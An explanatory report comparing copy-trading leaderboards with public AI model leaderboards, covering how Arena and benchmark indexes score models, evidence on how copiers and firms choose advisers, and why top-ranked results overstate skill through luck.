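# Delegating decisions to AI advisers chosen from public leaderboards: what copy trading shows

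## How copy trading and AI leaderboards work

Copy trading is a service that automatically repeats one trader's trades in another person's account. The trader is the leader, and the customer is the copier. To help customers find a leader, platforms publish a leaderboard, a public table that ranks advisers by a score, which in copy trading is usually a measure of profit. Several organisations publish leaderboards for the AI models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and a person with no time to try hundreds of models can pick one from the top.

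Copy trading and AI leaderboards both let people choose an adviser by rank and then rely on it, but copy trading has left much better records of the results. The European Securities and Markets Authority published guidance on copy trading as early as 2012, according to *Online Imitative Trading Practices* (2025), a report by IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators. Every copied trade has a date, a price and a profit or loss, so researchers can measure how much people gained or lost by choosing traders by rank. The results of an AI assistant's advice are seldom so easy to measure. Someone who follows a chatbot's suggestion about a tenancy dispute, for example, may never find out whether a different suggestion would have worked better. The copy trading results don't by themselves show what AI users should expect, and how well they apply may differ from one stage of the process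 to the next.

### One copy trade

In copy trading, a platform publishes the trading records of leaders, whose trades customers can copy. Australia's securities regulator told IOSCO that customers there can see information including a leader's stated strategy, open and recently closed trades, profit-and-loss statistics, leaderboard position and number of current copiers. The trading platform eToro also shows a risk score out of ten, which the consumer group Which? notes is based on only the last three months of volatility. The customer picks a leader and decides how much money to commit. eToro requires at least $200 per leader and lets customers copy up to 100 leaders at once. Copying carries no extra charge, according to eToro's *CopyTrader* page, and the platform pays the leaders.

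Suppose a copier commits $1,000 to a leader with a $50,000 account. The leader spends $5,000, or 10% of the account, on shares in one company. Under proportional copying, the platform buys $100 of the same shares for the copier, because $100 is 10% of $1,000. If the shares rise by 20%, the leader gains $1,000 and the copier gains $20, so both accounts grow by 2% before costs. When the leader sells, the platform sells the copier's shares as well. eToro calculates the percentage for each new trade from realised equity, which is cash plus the money already invested, without the gains or losses on positions still open.

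Proportional copying gives the copier a leader's current portfolio but not the leader's past gains. eToro's *What does automatic reallocation mean in CopyTrader™?* gives the example of an investor who splits money equally between two assets and whose split drifts to 60/40 as prices move. Someone who starts copying at that point gets a 60/40 portfolio but buys it at current prices, so they don't benefit from the earlier rise that lifted the leader up the table. The copier also starts with a small loss, because eToro values new positions at the selling price, which is lower than the buying price.

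A copier can stop copying at any time, close individual positions, or pause so that the account opens no new trades. eToro also has a copy stop-loss, which closes every position once the value of the copy falls to a set percentage of the money invested. The default is 40%, so a copier who commits $1,000 and leaves the setting alone can lose $600 before the system ends the copy. But the copier cannot withdraw funds, pause, or close individual positions while the platform adjusts the copier's holdings, for instance after the leader deposits money. The adjustment can take up to seven business days.

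### Copy, mirror and social trading

IOSCO distinguishes copy trading, mirror trading and social trading mainly by how automated they are. In copy trading, positions usually open and close without manual intervention, and the copier may not know about each one but has some choice over which leaders or recommendations to follow. Mirror trading relies more on algorithms and offers less choice, because the account copies every trade the chosen leader makes. Some regulators told IOSCO that brokers replace the leader with a program, which in some cases uses AI. In social trading, investors publish and discuss their trades in an online community but place their own orders.

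The three types of service overlap in practice, and most of the regulators that IOSCO surveyed did not distinguish between them. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority suspects that many services sold as copy trading are really mirror trading. eToro's service copies a leader's whole portfolio but lets the customer close individual positions, so it falls between IOSCO's descriptions of copy and mirror trading. IOSCO says copy trading tends to involve short-term trades in currencies, crypto-assets and other volatile products, so results from copy trading come mostly from a risky part of the market. IOSCO has also drawn up five good practices for platforms.

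### How AI leaderboards score models

The oldest kind of AI leaderboard uses a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) describes open benchmarks such as MMLU, which draws on practice tests for exams such as the US medical licensing exams. Anyone can rerun an open benchmark and check the score. But the questions circulate on the internet, where developers gather training text, so a model may have been trained on them. Some companies, such as Scale AI with its SEAL leaderboard, therefore keep their questions private and hire experts to judge the answers, but outsiders then have to trust the company.

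A model can also give different answers to the same question, so careful testers repeat the test. The research group Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, and publishes the average.

A composite index combines several benchmarks into one number. A well-known example is the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis describes in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In November 2026 the index covered nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth a quarter of the total. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka lists the category scores of Mistral Large 4, a French model, as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. Readers compare the model with others by the average of these scores, about 26, which doesn't show a programmer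 that its coding score is much lower.

The publisher sets the weights by judgement, and the tests change often. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models that mark some of the answers, which raised scores slightly. By November, a new major version had replaced that index. A composite score therefore needs to be reported with its version number.

Arena instead ranks AI models by public vote. The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was later called LMArena, and is now a company that sells evaluations to AI developers and other customers. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. Votes cast after the names appear do not affect the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Voting requires no answer key, so Arena can rank models on requests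 that no benchmark could mark, such as a wedding speech, and its scores measure what voters prefer.

Some leaderboards combine these methods. A test that accounts for 15% of Artificial Analysis' index includes comparisons in which AI judges choose between two pieces of work. In June 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added a table for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The table uses both votes and signs of trouble or success during the work, such as retries and users' disapproval.

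### From votes to a score

Arena converts votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons. Each AI model gets one number, R, and the gap between two numbers gives the probability that one model wins a vote against the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1 and the probability is 1/1.1, or 91%, which is odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 10 points gives 51%. On Arena's main text table of 22 November 2026, based on 9.2 million votes, first place led tenth by 26 points (Arena, 2026), which gives just under 54%.

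An Arena score of 1,500 is meaningful only in comparison with another score, because predictions depend on the gap between scores. Adding 500 to every score would change no prediction, and Arena calls its choice of scale "purely cosmetic".

Arena's software chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If model A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against model B, and these are the only two models, the gap between their scores is 400 × log₁₀(640/360), or about 100 points. With hundreds of models, the software fits all the scores together, so it can rank two models that no voter has compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200, and the formula predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

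The site originally ranked models with the Elo system used in chess. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the research group that founded the site, explains why the group dropped it. Elo ratings change after each game and give recent games more weight, which suits players whose performance changes over time. Most AI models stay the same after release, and LMSYS had a record of every vote, so it could weight all votes equally and get more stable scores. However, it warned that companies can change the models they host without notice.

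Giving each model a single score is a strong assumption, because voters disagree in patterned ways. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models and fitted separate rankings by language family. Grok 4 was among the top five overall but came last in the ranking from Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Its exact place in that ranking deserves some caution, because rankings based on few votes are imprecise, and a confidence interval measures how imprecise they are.

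### Confidence intervals

The votes on a leaderboard are a sample, so the scores would be somewhat different if different people had voted. A 95% confidence interval is a range around a score, calculated by a method whose ranges would include the true value in about 95 of 100 such samples.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one way to calculate a 95% confidence interval, the bootstrap. The method draws a new set of votes at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, and recomputes the scores. After 1,000 rounds, the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results. Arena used the bootstrap in its early years, and LMArena later switched to a faster direct formula. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many votes. Published error bars can represent different ranges. Epoch AI's extend one standard error either side of the average,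 so they are only about half as wide as a 95% interval.

LMArena's ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, comes with an example from 2025 votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 1,124 points and an interval from 1,118 to 1,131. Grok 4 came third with 1,093 points and an interval from 1,078 to 1,108. These intervals do not overlap, so Gemini's lead over Grok 4 is unlikely to be due to luck in the votes. OpenAI's o3 came fourth, with an interval from 1,073 to 1,086, which overlaps with Grok 4's.

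Arena now publishes a "rank spread" to show this. To find a model's best possible rank, Arena places above it only the rivals whose whole interval lies above its own. To find the worst, Arena places above it every rival whose interval reaches higher than the bottom of the model's own. Among the ten models in the 2025 example, Grok 4 would have been listed third in a table of bare ranks, but under this method it could have ranked anywhere from second to eighth.

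All of this accounts only for luck in the sample. Ten million more votes would shrink the intervals almost to nothing, but a reader still could not tell whether voters recognise a correct answer or whether their requests resemble the reader's own. Trading tables seem to offer even less, since the Australian regulator's list of what platforms display includes profit statistics and leaderboard positions but no margin of error.

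### From ranking to outcome

A public leaderboard affects the people who use it in several steps. It ranks advisers, and the ranking may reflect skill, luck or both. People then choose an adviser from it, with varying attention to price and risk. The advisers, or the companies behind them, respond to being ranked. A trader might take bigger bets to climb the table, and an AI developer might tune a model to please voters. Users then defer to their chosen adviser, which means acting on the adviser's recommendations without checking them independently. As a result, copiers gain or lose money, and AI users make better or worse decisions.

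How much a weakness at one stage matters depends on the other stages. A misleading table does little damage if its users check everything, and people who ignore good advice gain little even from an accurate table. The two systems also use different feedback. Leaders' profits and losses update the trading table, while Arena's voters judge an answer after reading it, usually before anyone has acted on it.

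Choosing an adviser, taking its advice and letting it act are separate decisions. Someone can ask the top model on a leaderboard about a pension and do nothing, while someone else reads the same answer and moves the pension. A third person can give an AI agent access to the account and learn what it did afterwards. Financial regulators already distinguish between the last two cases. IOSCO reports that customers in Israel can register for automatic execution or for a semi-automatic version that notifies them of each trade and leaves the decision to them. European rules treat automatic execution as portfolio management, while a service that needs the client's action before each trade may count as investment advice or as passing on orders.

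In copy trading, a person usually makes all three decisions with one click. Someone who asks a chatbot questions can reject each answer, but loses that chance after handing the task to an agent. In that respect, a copied trader is more like an AI agent that can spend money than an assistant that only answers questions.

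## How a ranking decides which adviser people choose

Copiers tend to choose leaders from the top of the platform's default list. The most detailed evidence comes from *Stranger Danger?* (Kawai, Soska and colleagues, 2024), which tracked two cryptocurrency platforms, TraderWagon and Bybit, between October 2022 and August 2023. Several other studies of copy trading support this, though only one is an experiment. Rank seems to matter less when people choose an AI model, where price, habit and the task also affect the choice.

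### Two platforms with different rankings

TraderWagon and Bybit let customers copy trades in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and have no expiry date. Traders can use leverage, which multiplies their gains and losses several times. Anyone could become a leader, the trader whom others copy, without credentials, yet the average copier entrusted $1,000 to $2,000 to a TraderWagon portfolio and about $500 to one on Bybit.

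TraderWagon's leaderboard ranked portfolios by return on investment over the previous 30 days, while Bybit's ranked them by the total profit that all of a leader's copiers had made in the previous seven days. Kawai and colleagues collected the rankings and the numbers of copiers from the platforms' public data feeds, at intervals ranging from ten minutes to twelve hours.

The researchers measured a portfolio's popularity as its number of copiers divided by the maximum the platform allowed. A portfolio with 50 copiers and room for 200 has a popularity of 0.25. Dividing by the maximum makes leaders with different limits comparable. On Bybit, for instance, a leader at the lowest level, Cadet, could have up to 100 copiers, and one at the highest level, Gold, up to 2,000.

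Popularity followed the default ranking on each platform. First place has the lowest rank number, so a negative correlation means that higher-ranked portfolios were more popular. On TraderWagon, the correlation between popularity and rank by 30-day return was −0.53 before the site changed its design in March 2023 and −0.57 afterwards. The correlation with rank by lifetime profit was −0.20 before the change and −0.06 afterwards. On Bybit, the correlation was −0.25 with rank by 30-day return and −0.65 with the default ranking. If copiers had independently decided that 30-day return was the best guide, it should have predicted popularity about equally well on both platforms.

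On Bybit, popularity also raises a leader's rank. If 1,000 copiers each make $10, their total of $10,000 ranks their leader above one whose 50 copiers each make $100. Kawai and colleagues found that the number of copiers was the main influence on a portfolio's place in the table. Part of Bybit's −0.65 therefore reflects copiers pushing a leader up the ranking, so TraderWagon's figures are better evidence that the ranking attracts copiers.

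Both sites' landing pages also showed short lists of top portfolios, sorted by other measures. These lists were much less closely linked to popularity than the full leaderboard was. Kawai and colleagues suggest that customers may have seen the short lists as advertisements and the leaderboard as more objective.

### What a place on the leaderboard page was worth

A portfolio on TraderWagon's leaderboard had both a high return and a prominent position, and either could attract copiers. To separate the two, Kawai and colleagues used quantile regression. An ordinary regression estimates how the average changes with each factor, but most portfolios had few copiers and a small number were nearly full, so the average described hardly any of them. Quantile regression estimates how a chosen percentile changes. The 50th percentile is the median, and the 90th shows what happens among the most popular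 portfolios. The equation has the same form at each percentile:

popularity = c + β₁ × return + β₂ × age + β₃ × listed + β₄ × top by profit + β₅ × formerly listed

"Return" is the portfolio's 30-day return minus the average for the top 100 portfolios, and "age" is the logarithm of the number of days since it opened. The other three factors are either 1 or 0. "Listed" is 1 if the portfolio's 30-day return ranked high enough for the leaderboard page, which showed 18 portfolios before the redesign and 20 afterwards. "Top by profit" is 1 if the portfolio ranked similarly high by lifetime profit (90-day profit after the redesign), a ranking customers could look up but did not see by default. "Formerly listed" is 1 if the portfolio had been on the page but had since dropped off. The coefficient β₃ estimates how much more popular a listed portfolio was than an unlisted one with the same return and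 age.

The regression used about 53,000 observations of the top 100 portfolios. The table gives the estimated differences in popularity, in percentage points.

| Factor | Median, before redesign | Median, after | 90th percentile, before | 90th percentile, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the leaderboard page | 22.3 | 12.9 | 76.7 | 62.4 |
| Top by profit | 15.1 | 11.9 | 34.7 | 21.4 |
| Formerly on the page | 6.0 | 4.3 | 58.5 | 51.3 |
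| Extra 100 points of return | 2.9 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

Most portfolios had room for 200 copiers, so the median differences of 22.3 and 12.9 points amount to about 45 and 26 extra copiers. An extra 100 percentage points of return came with at most 3 to 5 points of popularity, or six to ten copiers. A high return brought in many copiers mainly when it got the portfolio onto the page.

Copiers joined portfolios on the page faster than they left those that had dropped off it, which helps explain why some formerly listed portfolios stayed popular. Kawai and colleagues ran a second regression on the change in popularity over each half-day. Among the fastest-growing portfolios, those on the page gained 6 to 7 points more per half-day than those off it. Among the fastest-shrinking, portfolios that had dropped off the page lost an additional 1.3 to 1.4 points.

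### How leaders used the ranking, and what copiers got

A high rank on Bybit was a poor predictor of performance over the next two weeks. The platform promoted leaders to Gold if they deposited enough money and made consistent profits, and Gold leaders received 15% of their copiers' profits instead of the starting 10%. Newly promoted Gold portfolios stood near the top of the leaderboard, but some began to fall within two days, and most had dropped sharply after about six. Their copiers typically made money for about a week and then went into loss. Within ten days, a quarter of Gold portfolios showed combined losses of more than $15,000 for their copiers, although some of those positions were still open and could have recovered. Kawai and colleagues also cite earlier research that found that following high performers on other platforms could lead to losses.

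TraderWagon's rules made its ranking easy to game. A leader could run six portfolios at once, and could close a losing one and open another at any time. The median portfolio lasted 2.9 days. Kawai and colleagues followed one leader who opened dozens of portfolios during the study. The fourth reached the site's front page in February 2023, but most of the later ones closed at a loss within a few days. The leaderboard ranked each portfolio on its own record, so the leader's losses on other portfolios did not lower the fourth one's rank.

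A leader could reach the leaderboard without taking much risk. Suppose a leader puts $10 into a portfolio that gains when bitcoin rises and $10 into another that gains when it falls, both with tenfold leverage. If bitcoin rises by 5%, the first portfolio gains 50% and the second loses 50%. The leader has broken even, apart from fees, and can show copiers a portfolio with a 50% return. TraderWagon ranked portfolios by percentage return, so the small stake did not hurt the leader's ranking. Kawai and colleagues describe this strategy as a rational response to the rules, but they do not measure how many leaders used it.

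Leaders who reached TraderWagon's leaderboard page earned between about half and three-quarters of their total profit from commissions. TraderWagon leaders received 10% of each copier's profits and had no share in the losses. For example, if a leader made $100 on a portfolio and the copiers together made $2,000, the leader would collect $200 in commission, or two-thirds of the leader's $300 total.

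Bybit ranked leaders by their copiers' total profit. From April 2023, leaders could raise that total by opening additional accounts and copying themselves. This required more money than gaming a percentage return, but a leader could again offset the risk by betting both ways. Bybit banned leaders from holding several portfolios to hedge their bets, but Kawai and colleagues could not tell how strictly it enforced the ban.

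### How far the ranking caused the choice

The study gives good reason to think the leaderboard influenced copiers, but the size of the effect is uncertain. TraderWagon calculated a portfolio's place from its return, so the two are correlated (0.60) and their effects are hard to separate. The regression also assumes that each extra point of return attracts the same number of copiers. If copiers ignore ordinary returns and respond only to very high ones, some of that response would show up as an effect of being on the page.

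In March 2023, TraderWagon moved the leaderboard from its front page to a separate page, and the median advantage of a listed portfolio fell from 22.3 to 12.9 points. Kawai and colleagues take this as a sign that the layout mattered. However, the site also began to sort the leaderboard by seven-day return, while the regression still counted the top 20 by 30-day return as listed. Only 44% of the top 20 on one measure were also in the top 20 on the other. The estimated effect may therefore have fallen partly because the regression identified the listed portfolios less accurately.

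Kawai and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out every other explanation. They studied two platforms for less than a year, and the platforms differed in more than their rankings. They did not interview copiers about their reasons. Comparing the portfolios in 18th and 19th place, which had similar returns but appeared on different pages, would have come closer to an experiment. Better still, a platform could randomize the order and record whom people copied.

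Research on search engines makes it more plausible that the order of a ranking itself affects which adviser people choose. Kawai and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which people were less likely to find a page when it appeared lower in the results, and experiments by Epstein and colleagues in which the order of results influenced people's voting preferences. Kawai and colleagues' own data suggest that order still matters when people have hundreds or thousands of dollars at stake.

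### Returns, credentials and popularity

A larger study found that investors outside cryptocurrency also concentrated on the top performers. *What Drives Investment Flows into Social Trading Portfolios?* (Röder and Walter, 2019) analysed more than 5,300 portfolios on a European platform from June 2012 to June 2016. Traders managed virtual portfolios, and investors put in real money by buying certificates, exchange-traded products that matched the portfolios' performance. More than €955 million moved into and out of the certificates during the study period.

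Investors chased performance, moving money or trust to whoever had the best recent results. Higher returns attracted more money among the top performers but made little difference in the rest of the ranking. Investors in ordinary mutual funds also chase returns, but most studies find that higher returns attract more money to middling funds too.

The investors also judged traders by raw return, without adjusting for risk. Researchers make that adjustment with alpha, the part of a return that exposure to the wider market does not explain. Suppose the market rises by 20% and a trader who takes twice the market's risk gains 38%. The trader has beaten the market by 18 percentage points, but, ignoring interest, an investor could have gained about 40% by taking the same risk without the trader, so the alpha is about −2%. Röder and Walter cite earlier research finding that mutual fund investors respond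 most to a simple form of alpha. They suggest that investors on the platform may have relied on raw returns because the portfolios had no clear benchmark.

Portfolios that were more prominent on the platform's website also received more money, as did traders who regularly posted comments. These results support Kawai and colleagues' main conclusion, but they also strengthen the doubt about how large the effect is. If investors respond almost only to the very best returns, a regression that assumes every point of return matters equally will overestimate the effect of the leaderboard page.

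Kromidha and Li (2019), in *Determinants of leadership in online social trading*, concluded instead that a trader's credentials matter most in attracting copiers. They followed the top 250 traders on the platform Ayondo for 35 days in March and April 2017 and compared four kinds of information: credentials, trading volume, performance and risk. They removed each kind from their statistical model in turn. The model's sum of squared errors rose by 219% without credentials, by 3% without performance, and by even less without volume or risk.

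But the "credentials" in that model included whether a trader was popular with copiers. Popular traders had about 709 more copiers than others with similar records, while professional or institutional traders had only about 21 more than amateurs. Each additional year of trading experience was associated with fewer than four more copiers. The large result for credentials therefore comes mostly from popular traders having many copiers, which is close to true by definition. The sample also contained only the top 250 of about 1,100 traders. Performance may have helped them get into that group, but the study could not show how much.

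Kromidha and Li found evidence of herding, in which many people make the same decision because they follow each other or the same source. Traders who gained copiers in one period tended to gain more in the next, and copiers leaving led to more copiers leaving. A leaderboard that rewards popularity, like Bybit's, would strengthen this pattern.

Ayondo also let people practise with virtual money, so Kromidha and Li could compare them with people who traded real money. Popularity was the strongest factor for both groups. Measures of risk made a significant difference in the virtual accounts but not in the real ones, which is surprising if having money at stake makes people more careful. However, the study did not assign people to the groups at random, and the groups differed in other ways.

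### An experiment with copy trading

Only an experiment can fully separate the effect of what a platform displays from people's reasons for looking at it. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Gamification Revisited* (2024) reports one with 3,509 Canadian adults, which the regulator ran with the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company. Each participant received $10,000 in play money and traded six invented stocks over seven simulated weeks. The prices followed those of real, volatile technology stocks from 2021. Participants earned about $2 for taking part and up to $1.10 more if their portfolios did well.

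The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of about 700. A control group traded without any social features. A second group saw the weekly trades of one "high performing" trader and could copy them by hand. A third saw a feed of posts by other traders, and a fourth saw how many people had bought and sold each stock. In these three groups, the researchers used the social feature to promote the same stocks each week. The fifth group saw a leaderboard.

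The group that could copy a trader did 18% more of its trading in the promoted stocks than the control group. The social feed raised the figure by 12%, but the numbers of buyers and sellers had no detectable effect. The researchers think copying had the most influence because it required the least effort, since participants could see exactly what to buy and how much. The trader's choices made money in the first two weeks and then alternated between gains and losses.

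This shows that a trader's example can cause people to change their investments, even without automatic copying. It does not show that the words "high performing" caused the change, because no group saw the same trades from someone with an average record. The Ontario Securities Commission believes the experiment understates the effect in real life, because customers there can copy several traders, each with a single click. But it notes that participants had little other information about the stocks, which may have made the trader's example more influential than usual.

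The experiment's leaderboard ranked the participants themselves by weekly return, and they could not use it to choose someone to copy. The researchers expected the competition to make people trade more, but the leaderboard group made 14% fewer trades than the control group. Those in the middle of the table traded more than those near the top or bottom. The experiment tested both copying and a leaderboard, but not whether people choose a leader because of a high place on a leaderboard.

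### How developers and firms choose AI models

A copier has few ways to tell leaders apart besides their records. Even their fees are similar. Every TraderWagon leader took 10% of profits, and Bybit leaders took 10% to 15%. AI models vary much more in price, speed and the tasks they do well. A buyer can also try several models on the same work and compare the answers, whereas a copier learns little about a trader's skill in a week.

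The best evidence on these choices concerns software developers and firms. They usually reach a model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests, and pay by the token, a short piece of text. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) analysed usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud service and on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one API. It measured the models' capability, which it calls intelligence, with benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis.

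Buyers moved quickly to new models. The most-used model on OpenRouter typically kept its lead for only a few months in 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point that year. The ten leading models at the end of the study had together held 20% of the market four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier. In an earlier study, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Fradkin found that new models gained users rapidly and that their usage levelled off within weeks.

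Customers also moved towards more capable models. The token-weighted median intelligence score rose from 0.30 to 0.44 in the year to the end of 2025, according to a passage from the study's later journal version that appears in the newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Prices fell over the same period, and firms spent some of the savings on better models.

A model can lose its users just as fast. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks open models, which anyone can download and run. Meta's share of the tokens counted in the report fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, after the release of its Llama 4. Chinese developers took Meta's place, and one of them, DeepSeek, accounted for as much as 75.6% of the tokens in June.

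These shifts could mean that buyers follow leaderboards, but a more capable model would rank higher and also win more customers among people who never looked at a ranking. Kawai and colleagues could partly separate rank from performance because TraderWagon and Bybit ranked leaders by different measures. Researchers could try something similar with AI by finding models that rank high on Arena but low on the Intelligence Index, or the reverse, and checking which ranking better predicts usage.

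Much of the existing evidence suggests that rank is only one consideration when people choose a model. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly used models close to the best available, while people who wanted translation or role-play used much weaker ones. Even the model at the 90th percentile of usage had an intelligence score well below the highest on the market. For many tasks, buyers apparently decided that the leading model was not worth its higher price.

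Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, but their share of tokens on OpenRouter stayed below 30%. Buyers must therefore have valued something besides price and benchmark scores, perhaps reliability, the developer's reputation or quality on their own tasks. The Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* presents a theoretical model of a similarly divided market, in which customers who gain little from AI switch to cheap open models, while those who gain a lot stay with premium ones.

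Demirer and colleagues also estimated that a 10% price cut raised usage by slightly more than 10%. But their preferred estimate compares companies that sell access to the same model, so it mostly shows that customers look for a cheaper supplier once they have chosen a model. It shows less about whether a lower price would lead them to choose another model.

Habit probably matters as well. When Anthropic released a new version of its Claude Sonnet model, most of the new model's usage shifted from earlier versions of Sonnet, and rival developers lost little. A firm that has built its software around one family of models has good reason to adopt the next version, whatever its exact rank. Other releases, such as Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, gained many users without immediately taking them from existing models.

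Most firms also rely heavily on one model. The share of firms that used more than one in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most firms that used several sent more than 90% of their requests to a single model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation, in which firms try alternatives and then concentrate on one. A ranking may therefore influence which models firms test more than which one they keep.

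Rank does not seem to be the only thing that decides which AI model people use. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, compared Arena's data with OpenRouter's and found that the top of the ranking had become more crowded while usage had spread across more developers. Developers also kept their advantages in particular kinds of task. Buyers may be choosing models for those strengths, or they may see little reason to prefer the top model when scores are so close. On Bybit, by contrast, the number of portfolios grew steadily in 2023, but the number with any copiers stayed at around 2,000.

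When scores are close, firms should be more cautious about rank than some may be. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) warns that a firm that chooses by raw scores and ranks treats an uncertain order as settled and expects too much from the winner. AI companies have put effort into their rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines how developers could test several private versions of a model on Arena and disclose results selectively. This suggests that they expect to benefit from a high rank, but the benefit could come from publicity or investors as well as from customers.

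OpenRouter also publishes its own ranking, which orders models by the number of tokens they handle. Demirer and colleagues call these rankings influential but do not measure their influence. Like Bybit's leaderboard, OpenRouter's ranking is partly a measure of popularity. If developers choose models from the top of it, their choices will help keep those models there.

### How ordinary users choose an assistant

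Most of this evidence does not cover people who open ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and type a question. Demirer and colleagues exclude them and focus on business use. OpenRouter has a chatroom where people can pick a model by hand, and *Demand for LLMs* reports that it handled about 13 billion tokens in one week of April 2025. But people who visit a marketplace with hundreds of models are probably more interested in comparing them than the average user is.

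Usage figures also do not show why someone chose a particular assistant. A count of tokens does not distinguish people who looked at Arena from those who used the assistant that came with their phone, one a friend recommended or the only one their employer pays for. Researchers could survey users about their reasons, but users may not remember them accurately or realise that a ranking influenced them.

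Unlike developers, ordinary users usually choose an app rather than a model, and the company behind the app decides which model answers by default. If the company replaces that model, its customers may switch without deciding to. An employer can also move thousands of staff to another assistant with a single contract. In these cases, a leaderboard affects users only if it influenced the company or the employer.

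Rankings could therefore strongly affect people who have never seen a leaderboard. Suppose the maker of a tutoring app picks the top model on a public leaderboard. Every student who uses the app then relies on that ranking, probably without knowing it, whereas a copier on TraderWagon saw the list and chose from it.

Rank probably has less influence on people choosing an assistant directly than it had on copiers on TraderWagon. TraderWagon showed its leaderboard next to the button that started the copying, while people have to visit a separate site to consult Arena. The difference would shrink if an app showed a ranking in its own menu of models. The company could then measure the effect of rank directly by showing the same models to different users in a random order.

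## Why the top of a ranking overstates skill

A leaderboard score reflects both skill and luck, and whoever is in first place has usually had good luck. Someone who picks the top entry should therefore expect its later results to be worse than those on the leaderboard. The drop is very large for traders and small for AI models with tens of thousands of votes, although luck still helps decide which of the leading models comes first.

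### Estimating skill from a score

Suppose each adviser's score has two parts:

score = skill + luck

Skill is the average score an adviser would get over an unlimited number of tests of the same kind. Luck is whatever else raised or lowered the score on a particular test, such as a rising market or questions that happened to suit a model. Luck averages zero over many tests and is unrelated to skill.

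The best estimate of skill starts at the group's average and moves only part of the way towards the adviser's score:

estimated skill = group mean + r × (score − group mean)

r = skill variance / (skill variance + luck variance)

Variance measures how widely values spread, and its square root is the standard deviation. The fraction r is the slope of the straight line that best predicts skill from score. It equals the covariance of skill and score divided by the variance of the score. Because luck is unrelated to skill, the covariance equals the variance of skill, and the variance of the score is the variance of skill plus the variance of luck. If skill and luck both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the line gives the exact average skill at each score. Statisticians call adjusting scores this way shrinkage.

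Suppose a class averages 50 on a quiz, one student gets 70, and skill and luck contribute equally to the differences in scores, so r is one half. The best estimate of that student's skill is 60. Students who got 70 will average about 60 on a second quiz of the same kind, even though their skill hasn't changed. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones when luck contributed to them.

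The same thing happens in AI tests. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) re-examined SkillsBench, a benchmark that compares AI agents' results with and without packaged instructions. In cases where agents had succeeded in at least 80% of trials without them, adding the instructions seemed to lower the success rate by 16.1 percentage points. In other trials of the same cases, which had been held back from the selection, the drop was only 0.5 points. Most of the apparent harm came from selecting cases whose first trials had gone unusually well.

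### The best of a thousand traders

A fair die averages 3.5, but the higher of two fair dice averages about 4.5. Leaderboards have the same bias. On average, the trader in first place has had better luck than a trader picked at random, because good luck helped decide who came first.

The bias grows with the number of competitors. If nobody has any skill and luck follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 results is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. This rises to 2.5 for the best of 100, 3.2 for the best of 1,000, and 3.9 for the best of 10,000.

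If 1,000 traders have monthly returns that are pure luck, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10%, the best of them will make about 32% in a month. The leaderboard will show that 32%, but the trader's expected return for the next month is zero.

If the traders also differ in skill, with a standard deviation of 1% a month, the skill variance is 1 and the luck variance is 100, so r is 1/101, or about 0.01. The top trader's return is still between 32% and 33%, but that trader's expected edge over the average trader is about 0.3% a month, and the chance of a better-than-average result next month is about 51%. One of the thousand traders probably has an edge of about 3% a month, but the ranking is too noisy to identify that person.

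These figures depend on the assumed spread of skill. If its standard deviation were 3%, the top trader's expected edge would rise to about 2.8%, still less than a tenth of the displayed return. Traders who hold the same coins also share some of their luck. This narrows the gap between the best of them and the rest, but a rising market can make everyone on the leaderboard look more skilled than they are.

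TraderWagon's ranking used only 30 days of results, and a longer record reduces the effect of luck slowly. Averaging over several months divides the variance due to luck by the number of months, so with a skill spread of 1%, skill and luck contribute equally to a trader's average only after 100 months, more than eight years.

### When an extreme result is a bad sign

When luck varies by the same amount for every trader, the top trader is still the best single choice, if only by a little. But traders use very different amounts of leverage. Suppose monthly luck has a standard deviation of 5% for 900 cautious traders and 20% for 100 reckless ones, while skill has a standard deviation of 1% in both groups.

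The best cautious trader makes about 16% and the best reckless one about 50%. Around 20 reckless traders will beat the best cautious one, enough to fill TraderWagon's leaderboard page. Multiplying each return by r, which is 1/26 for the cautious group and 1/401 for the reckless group, gives an expected edge of about 0.6% a month for the best cautious trader and about 0.1% for the reckless trader in first place.

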